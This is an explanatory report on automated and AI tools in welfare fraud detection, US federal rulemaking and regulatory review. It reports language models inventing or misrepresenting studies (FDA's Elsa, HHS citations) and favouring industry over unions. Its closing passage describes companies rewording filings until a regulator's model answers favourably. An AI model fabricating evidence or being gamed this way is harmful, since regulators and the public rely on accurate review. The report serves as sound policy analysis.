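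Profiling continued after the scandal. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes another discriminatory system, used by the Dutch student finance agency to look for fraud, and criticises the lack of proactive oversight. Agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia have also used systems that appear to flag certain groups disproportionately, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

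### Robodebt, a similar harm without AI

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, did comparable damage using arithmetic. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the software divided that total by 26.

A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings while on benefits. The software would average the income over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate A$13,000 in unreported earnings. The agency then asked the claimant to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and at its peak the scheme sent out about that many notices in a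 week.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish such decisions, other claimants did not know about them. The government conceded the point in the Federal Court only in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission described the scheme in 2023 as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

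A law limited to AI, or to systems that learn, would not have covered Robodebt, but a rule for any automated step towards a debt would have.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam officials knew this history when they designed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, was shocked when he heard of the plan. Officials went ahead, but with unusual care, consulting outside experts and eventually giving journalists extensive access to the experiment.

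Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, which did not include nationality or gender. According to Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, they came from municipal records on matters such as income, assets, family composition and earlier claims. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that a caseworker can see which inputs raised the score.

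The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that early tests still showed bias, first against migrants and men. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less, until the model wrongly flagged the groups at similar rates. The model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes the pilot that followed, from April to July 2023, in which the model labelled real applications as worth investigating or not and an employee checked each result.

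In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. Smart Check was supposed to lead to fewer investigations, but it mostly led to more, and these were hardly more likely to find a real problem than investigations under the old process. The city abandoned it. The weights had balanced the errors in a set of old cases, but new applicants evidently differed in ways the weights did not account for.

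When employees in the pilot investigated a flagged application and found nothing wrong, they learned that the model had made a mistake. But nobody investigated the applications it passed over, so nobody knew how often those contained errors or which applicants were involved. Investigating a random sample would have shown this, but it would also have subjected innocent applicants to an investigation that nothing in their files justified. The IRS accepts this drawback in its random audits, which check a return almost line by line. A city might reasonably decide that a lighter check is enough for people who need money for food.

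### Which safeguard fits which failure

Different checks would have caught these failures, and some were possible before anyone was harmed.

| Failure | Safeguard | When it could have worked |
|---|---|---|
| IRS scores concentrated on credit errors | Audit rates by estimated race, and random audits to compare targets | Years before 2023, since the IRS already ran random audits |
| Nationality raised Dutch risk scores | Independent review of the inputs | Before the model's launch in 2013 |
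| Dutch caseworkers saw no reasons | Reasons with every score, and blind tests of reviewers | From the first reviews |
| Small gaps in proof cost parents a year's benefit | Repayment in proportion to the error | Before the first demand |
| Robodebt treated an average as proof | Binding legal approval before launch | 2014 |
| Smart Check did no better than staff | Trial on real applications | 2023, when it did work |

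The office can easily run a blind test by mixing some randomly chosen files with the high-scoring ones, hiding the scores and comparing what reviewers find in each group. If reviewers object to the random files just as often, the score isn't helping the office choose files. If they object more often when they can see the scores, the scores are influencing their judgement.

Reviewing a model's inputs is the most familiar safeguard and probably the easiest to overrate. It would have removed nationality from the Dutch model but found nothing wrong at the IRS, which had no data on race. Smart Check passed such a review and was still biased. Measuring outcomes by group works in all three cases, but it requires an agency to hold or estimate sensitive facts about people, which many Europeans oppose for good historical reasons. The American researchers reduced that problem by keeping the names and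 addresses with a few Treasury economists, who passed on anonymised results.

Appeals protect people only if successful ones change the office's practice. Carney's rulings helped individual Australians while the scheme carried on, and Dutch parents could appeal, but the court sided with the authority for years. Benefit recipients seem to sense this weakness. In the study the Max Planck Society describes, the prospect of a right of appeal increased their trust in AI only slightly. A stronger rule would suspend collection while an appeal is pending and require the office to review all similar cases whenever it loses.

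Public registers help outsiders ask questions, provided the entries are complete. A 2013 entry listing Dutch citizenship among the model's inputs might have alerted a journalist or a lawyer years earlier. But agencies write their own entries. GAO found that even the IRS's internal inventory omitted several AI tools for building criminal cases, and that 65 of the 126 uses it did list were exempt from publication because they were sensitive or still in research. Models that choose whom to investigate are especially likely to stay secret, since an agency can argue that publishing the details would help people avoid detection. Somebody outside the agency therefore needs the power to inspect its systems and compare them with the list.

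## Language models in US federal rulemaking

Some US agencies now use language models to help write new rules and look for old ones to repeal, while tax and benefits offices use models to apply existing rules. Anyone harmed by a rule can sue the agency, and a judge will examine the agency's reasons. This check is much older than AI, and it works best on mistakes that appear in the published text.

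### How an agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the procedure for federal rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone to submit comments, which may contain "data, views, or arguments". After considering the comments, it publishes the final rule. The binding text goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, and a preamble, often much longer, explains the agency's choices and answers the significant comments. If someone sues, the court must set aside a rule it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious".

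The Supreme Court explained those words in 1983, in *State Farm*. An agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. The Court ruled against the Transportation Department, which had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. Agencies therefore need good reasons to repeal a rule as well as to make one. They usually have to invite public comments before doing either.

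Agencies can receive an overwhelming number of public comments on proposed rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, three-quarters of them to the Federal Communications Commission, and used language models to match comments to the provisions they discussed. Agencies took wording directly from about 11% of the matched comments on provisions they changed, and from 26% of those on provisions they added. Human reviewers confirmed only 80% of a small sample of these cases, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower. Even so, losing a comment may change the rule an agency ends up with.

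### A plan to repeal half of all federal rules

In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the Trump administration. DOGE proposed using AI to repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026, arguing that no statute required them. Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* reports that DOGE named one tool for the job SweetREX, after its creator, a third-year economics undergraduate. He pitched it to the housing department, but it is unclear whether anyone there used it, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

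DOGE expected its plan to save 93% of the working hours that repealing regulations normally takes. Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the plan gave a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, think a court would probably reject a rule made this way. The APA requires an agency to consider the relevant material before it acts, and an official who approves a repeal in 12 minutes has barely considered it. Courts also expect an agency that relies on a computer model to explain its assumptions and defend its methods. For a language model, that would include explaining how officials chose it, what they asked it and how they checked its answers. The argument applies older cases to a new technology, and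 Ascher and Lewis call it provisional.

The wave of repeals DOGE expected in autumn 2025 did not arrive. Aida records in *Ticking the Boxes* that DOGE has since disbanded. DOGE's former general counsel has written that even with every available AI tool, agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

### Gemini at the Transportation Department

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules help prevent aircraft crashes and gas pipeline explosions. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration in December 2025. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest.

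Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting in January that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted staff to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting.

No published measurement supports the 80 to 90% figure. In the demonstration, the presenter typed in a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part that airlines and pipeline companies must obey. The presenter described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", but courts look in the preamble for the agency's reasons.

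Faster drafting doesn't shorten the other steps either. Suppose a rule takes 24 months and staff spend four of them writing. If Gemini cut the writing to a day, the rule would still take about 20 months, because staff would have to gather evidence, wait for comments and answer them as before.

Several employees objected that rule-writers need to know the subject as well as the existing statutes and court decisions, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Another employee thought the presenter wanted staff to proofread the machine's output. Such proofreading is highly prone to automation bias, because tired readers are unlikely to question fluent text.

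Since Trump returned to office, the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. The losses make help with drafting more attractive, but they also leave fewer people to catch errors in the drafts.

A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which had not yet been published. The department did not reply to questions. Zerzan had called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but a senior technology official in the administration dismissed such talk as marketing.

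### Sorting comments and searching for old rules

Other agencies have mostly reported narrower uses. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) mentions a Treasury tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft regulatory documents. This is the reported use closest to DOGE's plan, but the Treasury's description of the tool doesn't show that the department has repealed anything with it. The Small Business Administration has used a language model to find rules that affect small firms, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The Department of Veterans Affairs implied in a final rule that it had used AI somehow, but declined to explain.

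Sorting comments is more common, and at least seven agencies report using AI to help analyse them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also plans to sort comments with AI, under human supervision. However, National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (April 2026) found that the EPA's use of AI lagged behind its stated plans.

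Counting supporters and opponents is a poor way for an agency to prepare its response to public comments, because a comment matters legally for its arguments and not as a vote. For example, a pipeline engineer might support a proposed safety rule but warn that the valve it requires sticks in cold weather. Software that files the letter under "supports" would classify it correctly, but that label leaves out the warning, which is the only part the agency must answer.

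### The case for drafting with AI

Complex rules can take years to write and revise, and if a rule would prevent crashes, people die in the meantime. Ascher expects the next administration to have a lot to do and fewer people to do it, whichever party wins. He thinks current language models can review research, set out competing views, argue against a proposal and improve the prose, much as a junior lawyer would.

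Judges now defer less to agencies' readings of ambiguous provisions, so officials have more reason to spell out what should happen in each situation. Above the Law's *Trump Admin Plans To Let AI Write Transportation Regulations* (2026) criticises the Transportation Department's plan but argues that AI could improve rules if experienced lawyers used it for first drafts.

Clearing out obsolete rules may be the best use. The Code of Federal Regulations runs to well over 100,000 pages, and no official has read it all. A model could search it for deadlines that have passed, programmes that Congress has abolished and forms that nobody uses. A lawyer could check each suggestion in minutes by reading the rule and looking up the programme, and false alarms would do little harm. DOGE's test was much harder to apply, because determining whether a statute requires a rule can take weeks of legal research.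 Even a rule that no statute requires may be worth keeping, as the airbag rule was.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026), an economist who studies regulation, doubts that extra capacity alone will improve decisions. He argues that agencies with unchanged incentives may use AI to produce better-looking justifications for what they already wanted to do, and he would make agencies accountable for results. Nick Caputo, the law professor whose more hopeful essay Broughel was answering, agrees that the incentives matter. An agency can count the rules it drafts in a month, but it may take years to find out whether any of them prevented an accident, so the count is likely to get more attention.

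### Hennepin County v. HHS

In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington ruled on government documents with citations that looked AI-generated. Congress funds grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, and most of the money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. In June the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications under new terms that required applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy", a vague term for understanding how a healthy body functions. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profits sued.

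HHS had cited public health studies in its discussion of body literacy. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), some appeared not to exist and others appeared not to support HHS's claims. Judge Christopher Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration filed for the plaintiffs, five of seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two of the five seemed to be entirely invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Language models often produce such errors, called hallucinations, because they generate plausible text whether or not it is true. But the court did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI, and HHS could have made the same errors without it.

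Most of the faults behind the injunction would have remained even if all seven cited articles had been real and relevant. Cooper concluded that the new policy was probably arbitrary and capricious. HHS had told grant recipients not to "normalize" teenage sexual activity but had not defined the word. The government did not rebut the plaintiffs' evidence that teaching only abstinence is generally ineffective. HHS also gave no reason for requiring every applicant to teach body literacy, and it did not properly explain why it had broken with its earlier approach.

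*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the policy until the court's final ruling. It did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether the court had the power to do so. The dispute was about grant policy, not a formal rule that had gone through public comment. But the same test of arbitrariness applies to both, so a judge might treat invented studies in a rule's preamble the same way. The decision is preliminary and sets no standard for how agencies may use AI.

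The opinion's response to an argument made at the hearing may matter more for AI drafting. The government's lawyer said that not all the programmes had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper gave this no weight, because a court may consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. If an agency publishes a model's reasoning without checking it, its lawyers can't substitute better reasons after somebody sues.

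### What a challenger cannot see

The plaintiffs in Hennepin County could look up the articles, so they did not need to know whether HHS had used AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, discusses rules whose text gives no such clue. She argues that a challenger has to know which rule AI helped to write before claiming that the agency's use of AI broke the APA. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, and AI-generated text can pass undetected.

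Under a doctrine called the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials have done their work properly unless someone produces evidence that they haven't. The agency holds that evidence, which makes a challenge harder. Dooling notes that agencies' use of contractors to write rules had already weakened the assumption that officials controlled the writing, and she thinks AI destroys it. She accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist, but insists that people must make the policy decisions.

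Who wrote a rule can matter even when its published reasons look sound. Readers can find some mistakes in the text, including false citations, but others leave no trace there. If software omitted the pipeline engineer's warning from a summary, the preamble would still read smoothly. The engineer would notice that nobody had answered, but could not tell whether an official had read the letter and thought it unimportant or had never seen it. At an event covered by Government Executive (2025), a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission suggested that challengers might also want to know something else the text would not show, namely who had influenced the model itself and whether an industry had paid for it.

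Courts may already be able to require agencies to disclose some uses of AI in rulemaking. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher points out that agencies must reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule and explain any computer model they relied on. He suggests that members of the public use the comment period to ask whether the agency used AI, which product it chose, what prompts staff entered, what output they got and how they checked it. An agency can't easily ignore such a comment, because it probably has to give a reasoned reply to the legal arguments. Ascher acknowledges that the duty to disclose may not cover every use of AI, and it would be odd to strike down a safety rule because someone used a chatbot to correct its grammar. It might be useful to require disclosure only when the output affected which evidence officials saw or which policy they chose.

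Congress also requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. An inventory can show that a department has a tool for sorting comments, but someone challenging a rule needs to know what the tool did with the comments on that rule.

### Using only what staff can check

Disclosure helps outsiders after the fact, while Ascher's main principle in *Some First Principles* applies to the agency itself. Under it, the agency should not use a model's output when checking it is impracticable, meaning that a proper check would take about as much work as doing the task without the model. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision by reading the decision. The claim that a rule is consistent with every relevant decision is much harder to check, because the lawyer would have to find them all.

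Ascher isn't sure whether summaries of comments pass this test. Staff can easily confirm that a summary describes a particular letter correctly, but they have to read the letters themselves to find out what it omits. He suggests comparing the software's summary with a sample of comments that staff have independently judged significant.

Suppose a proposal attracts 5,000 significant comments. Staff pick 300 of them at random and find that the software has covered every one. If the software had missed 1% of the comments, a sample of 300 would still contain none of the missed ones about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so staff can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that it missed about 50 comments. To lower that number to five, they would have to check about 2,250 comments, which is nearly half the work the software was supposed to save.

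Collecting the sample also takes time. If one comment in 20 is significant, staff would have to read about 6,000 comments to find 300 significant ones.

If a language model has a 1% error rate, that may be acceptable in a market survey, but in rulemaking a court can strike down a rule because the agency failed to answer a single important objection. Tired officials also miss comments, and courts have already had to consider badly skewed summaries written by staff. If people miss 3% of comments, it would be unfair to require the software to miss none. Agencies could compare the two by testing them on the same comments.

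Ascher also recommends that staff ask a model the same question several times, since varying answers reveal uncertainty. He trusts consistent answers too much, because a model that misses a certain kind of argument may miss it every time. His advice that agencies generate no more text than their staff have time to review is sounder. At the Transportation Department, the number of experienced lawyers would then limit output, however quickly Gemini could produce drafts.

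### Whether models raise the points that people raise

Officials could also ask a model to predict objections before they publish a proposal. The DOCKET benchmark, which Spangher and colleagues built from their collection of comments, tests how well models do this. They used a language model to break 13,824 comments on 558 past proposals into 43,371 distinct claims. They then asked five models how each proposal should change, and other models compared the answers with what people had written.

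Only 18 to 30% of the claims each model made matched a claim that a person had made. The models were much better at imitating the public's writing style, and 65 to 80% of their writing habits matched those of real commenters. Their comments were also spread over nearly the whole proposal, while people concentrated on the provisions that affected them. The table compares the claims of one model, GPT-5-mini, with those of human commenters.

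| Kind of claim | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Argues about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argues from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argues from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Spangher and colleagues also measured how often models and human commenters agreed when they addressed the same point. The models usually agreed most with government bodies or industry and least with labour unions. GPT-5 agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 47% for government and 26% for unions. Unions were also unpopular with other human commenters, but less so than with the models. About three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

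Telling a model to write as a union representative did little to fix this. Most models wrote several times as many claims but still missed much of what unions had said. Giving GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other rules worked better, raising its share of matching claims from 18% to 25%. Spangher and colleagues infer that the models need information more than instructions. That seems plausible, since what a railway worker knows about problems on night shifts may not be written down anywhere until the worker submits a comment.

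A claim that matches no actual comment may still be valid, because a model might identify a real problem that every commenter missed. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which the researchers ran with little reasoning, and agencies could now use much stronger ones. The benchmark also tests whether models can write comments, while agencies mostly use them to sort comments. A model that fails to predict a union's comments may still summarise them accurately. Spangher and colleagues worry that summaries would lean towards procedure in the same way, but they did not test this.

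Agencies could test the software with the same data, which link past comments to the agencies' published responses. Ascher has proposed running the software on finished rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis. Staff could count how many of the comments the agency answered are missing from the software's summaries, and check whether it omits comments from unions more often than those from companies. They would have to check the links first, since language models made most of them. An agency that published the results with each new rule would give challengers some of the evidence that Dooling says they lack.

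## Language models as reviewers inside regulators

Besides writing rules, regulators judge what companies submit, such as a plan to test a new drug or a bank's method of measuring its risks. A submission can run to thousands of pages, and some regulators now use language models to help read them. Most of these documents are confidential, so few outsiders could notice what a model missed.

### Elsa at the FDA

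The FDA, which licenses AI medical devices, also uses AI itself. In June 2025 it gave all its staff Elsa, an assistant based on a language model. At the launch the FDA said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare product labels and write code for databases. Staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial plans and identify high-priority inspection targets.

According to The FDA Group's *FDA Launches Its AI Tool 'Elsa' Ahead of Schedule*, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said a reviewer used Elsa to finish in six minutes a task that had taken two to three days. This anecdote means little unless we know how long the reviewer spent checking Elsa's output. If the task used to take 20 hours and a proper check takes 15, the reviewer saves about a quarter of the time, not 99%. The FDA's announcements of the first version and the 2026 upgrade give no error rate or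 measured time saving.

Some staff had poor results. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) mentions reports that Elsa invented studies and misrepresented real research. Two senior officials told RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, that Elsa named the previous commissioner as the current one because its training data ended in April 2024. Anyone at the FDA would notice that mistake, but an invented study looks like ordinary evidence until somebody tries to find it, which makes it more dangerous.

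Early versions of Elsa could not search the agency's files, so staff had to upload documents. Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, works with HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. A reviewer of a surgical implant could search earlier applications, similar devices and injury reports with one query. But Athni warns that errors could spread further. If Elsa retrieves the wrong trial, the same mistake could end up in the summary, the chart and the draft letter to the company.

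Elsa 4.0 also lets staff build custom agents. In December 2025 the agency had announced plans to use agents in premarket reviews and inspections (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Elsa began by summarising documents for reviewers, and may therefore end up doing parts of the review.

It is less clear who is in charge of this. Makary and the chief AI officer had left by July 2026. The agency has named a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*, but it had an acting commissioner again in December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Under a recent executive order, the FDA (2026) now calls all AI "super intelligence", including products far too limited to meet the usual definition.

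The FDA says that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" when they use Elsa. If they literally verified everything, most of the tool's benefit would be lost, because staff would have to read the original documents to find omissions, as they would with summaries of public comments. This would also require many staff, but the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and rehired only some of them. The agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

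### Finding precedents for bank supervisors

A project at the European Central Bank (ECB) uses a language model for a much smaller task. The ECB supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Many banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and they need the ECB's approval to do so. ECB inspectors write up each fault in these models as a "finding". A supervisory team then decides on measures, such as requiring the bank to correct the model or limiting its use. Banks with the same fault should receive similar measures, but the choice depends largely on expert judgement.

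*LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (Aarab, 2025) describes a search system that compares a new finding with about 7,000 earlier ones and lists the most similar, together with the measures that followed. Aarab works at the ECB but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. The system only retrieves past decisions, and supervisors write the new one.

The search begins with the law. Each finding is linked to articles of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, and the system calculates how far two findings overlap:

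overlap = number of articles that both findings cite / number of articles that at least one of them cites

It discards any old finding with an overlap below one third. Suppose a new finding cites articles 179, 180 and 182. An old finding that cites 180 and 182 has an overlap of 2/3 and is kept, while one that cites 180, 185 and 186 has an overlap of 1/5 and is discarded. A similar test considers how closely the cited articles are related, so two paragraphs of the same article count as close.

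The system then scores the remaining findings in two ways and averages the scores. One score counts shared words, giving rare words more weight. The other comes from a small language model that converts each finding into a list of numbers, so that two findings about the same problem get similar numbers even if their wording differs. Aarab trained this model by deleting half the words in each text and having it reconstruct the original.

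Nobody had marked which of the 7,000 findings were similar, and doing so would have cost too much, so Aarab mixed a few known matches with random samples of other findings and checked how high the system ranked the matches. A search scores 1 if the first match is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third. The table shows the average scores.

| Ranking method | Without the legal filter | With the legal filter |
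|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Shared words | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Language model | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Both combined | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The best possible score was about 0.95, because some random findings were probably real matches that nobody had identified. With the filter on, the language model added almost nothing to a word search. Much of the system's success seems to come from the links between findings and legal articles, which raise the score of even a random ordering to 0.63.

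Experts also judged the results for seven real findings. The combined method scored 0.82 and the word search 0.75. With only seven findings, a single match moving from second place to first could produce that gap.

Aarab concludes that the system saves time and improves the measures, but the tests covered only the rankings. The design is still sensible for a regulator, because a supervisor can open each precedent and decide whether it fits. A missing precedent is harder to notice, and an old one may mislead after the rules change. Aarab suggests that a later version could use a generative model to propose the measures, with thorough validation. Supervisors would then start from a suggested answer instead of a set of examples, which would make automation bias more likely.

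### Can a model judge compliance with the EU AI Act?

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the judgement itself. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before putting them on the market. According to estimates cited in the paper, assessing each system can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Regulators therefore have at least a year to find out whether models can help with these assessments.

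Companies rarely publish the technical files that such an assessment relies on, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write 120 extracts from fictional ones. The model first generated descriptions of AI systems for eight uses, including exam proctoring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. For each system and each of five articles of the Act, it then wrote a plan for whether and how the system would break the article, followed by documentation to match. The articles cover risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Two-thirds of the plans included a violation.

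Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, scored the extracts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people scoring each extract. Their agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict scorer and one unusually lenient one, and agreement rises to 0.786 without them.

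The researchers took the middle of the three scores as the right answer and compared ten models with it, using a measure called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

Squaring penalizes large errors more heavily, so one four-point error counts as much as sixteen one-point errors. The table gives four of the results. A positive lean means the model was more lenient than the experts.

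| Model | Weighted kappa | Average lean | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 | 0.56 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 | 0.78 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of the experts on all but 7 of the 120 extracts. o3 mini was more lenient than the experts on 54% of extracts and stricter on fewer than 2%, whereas a regulator that wants to catch violations would prefer a reviewer that errs on the strict side. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but also less accurate.

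These scores don't show that Gemini is more consistent than lawyers. The 0.863 compares Gemini with the experts' median score, which hides their disagreement, while the 0.651 compares the experts with one another. Experts gave one credit-scoring extract scores of 1, 5 and 5, so a model that answered 5 was counted as exactly right, although one expert thought the system very probably broke the law. Stronger models have come out since, but a benchmark with such uncertain answers can't measure much further improvement.

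The invented files are a bigger limitation. The labellers mostly found them plausible, but GPT-4.1 mini wrote each violation into the text, so a careful reader could find it there. A real company may leave a fault out of its file or not know about it. It may also describe human oversight procedures that its staff ignore. Assessors find these problems by inspecting the product, interviewing staff and asking follow-up questions, none of which the benchmark includes. A regulator could learn more by testing models on old files from real companies, particularly files for products in which an inspection later found a fault.

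Regulators that want to give software only the easy legal conditions and leave the rest to people would do better to sort the conditions themselves, once for each rule, than to have a language model do it. A few lines of code can check whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgement. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) had four models sort conditions into these two kinds, and their answers differed on 65% of those from the AI Act. Of 231 conditions from the Act and American financial guidance, GPT-4o classified 41 as ones that code could settle, and Llama classified 145. Rhodes works for a company with a commercial interest in the subject, and a model supplied many of the reference answers, so the paper's error rates are uncertain. But the disagreement between models doesn't depend on those answers.

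### When companies write with AI

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA an application summarising its laboratory and animal studies. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoIND, a program that drafts these summaries with a version of GPT-4. Weave, which makes AutoIND, and the drug company Takeda paid for the study. Some of the researchers are employees and shareholders of Weave, and nearly all the others own shares in Takeda.

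The researchers gave AutoIND about 30,000 pages of reports from two of Takeda's past applications. It drafted the summaries in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, compared with the roughly 100 hours that Takeda's writers estimated for each by hand, a reduction of about 97%. The comparison covers only the first draft. A single assessor gave the drafts 70% and 78% of the possible marks.

The drafts were three to five times as long as experts' summaries, and they described methods at length but gave results too little prominence. Every draft also left out a required analysis of the doses prepared for the animals. Eser and colleagues had named this omission in advance as an example of a critical error, yet they report finding no critical errors.

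Companies will presumably edit such drafts, and newer models should write better ones, but long documents now take much less work to produce and almost as much work as before to read carefully. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications a year with summaries of 200 pages. If applications rise by half and summaries double in length, its staff will have 60,000 pages to read instead of 20,000. They may then need a model to shorten text that companies used models to lengthen, and information could be lost each time. Page limits would be an easy way to guard against this.

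AI may also help companies discover more drugs to submit. *How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 Hyperdimensional essay by Dean Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, predicts record backlogs at the FDA towards the end of the decade. Elsa might not speed up reviews enough to prevent them. For example, if reading takes 40% of a reviewer's time and Elsa halves that share, the reviewer can finish 25% more applications, which would not keep up with a 50% increase in applications.

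### Depending on the same few suppliers

Elsa first ran on Anthropic's Claude in Amazon's government cloud, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). In early 2026 President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. The health department then told its employees to stop using Claude, and Elsa switched to Google's Gemini. One FDA employee, quoted in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, said the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts and that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

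The dispute forced the FDA to change its reviewers' main AI model for reasons unrelated to how well Claude reviewed drug studies. A column in Clinical Leader (2026) warns that if staff used both models on one application, the file might contain inconsistent analyses, which could help someone challenge the decision in court. Elsa now also runs in Google's cloud, so a single company supplies both the model and the computers. A supplier might also have a stake in the agency's decisions if it or a sister company makes drugs or devices. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reports that Robert Califf, a former commissioner, warned of conflicts of interest in such partnerships.

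Drug companies can buy the same models the FDA uses. Suppose a company checks its drafts with a model, the regulator checks the submission with a model, and each model misses 10% of the serious flaws it could find. Only 1% of flaws will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but it could be 10% if they are the same model with the same blind spots. A company could also run its file through the model before submitting it and change the wording until the answer was favourable. Marino and colleagues warn of this kind of manipulation.

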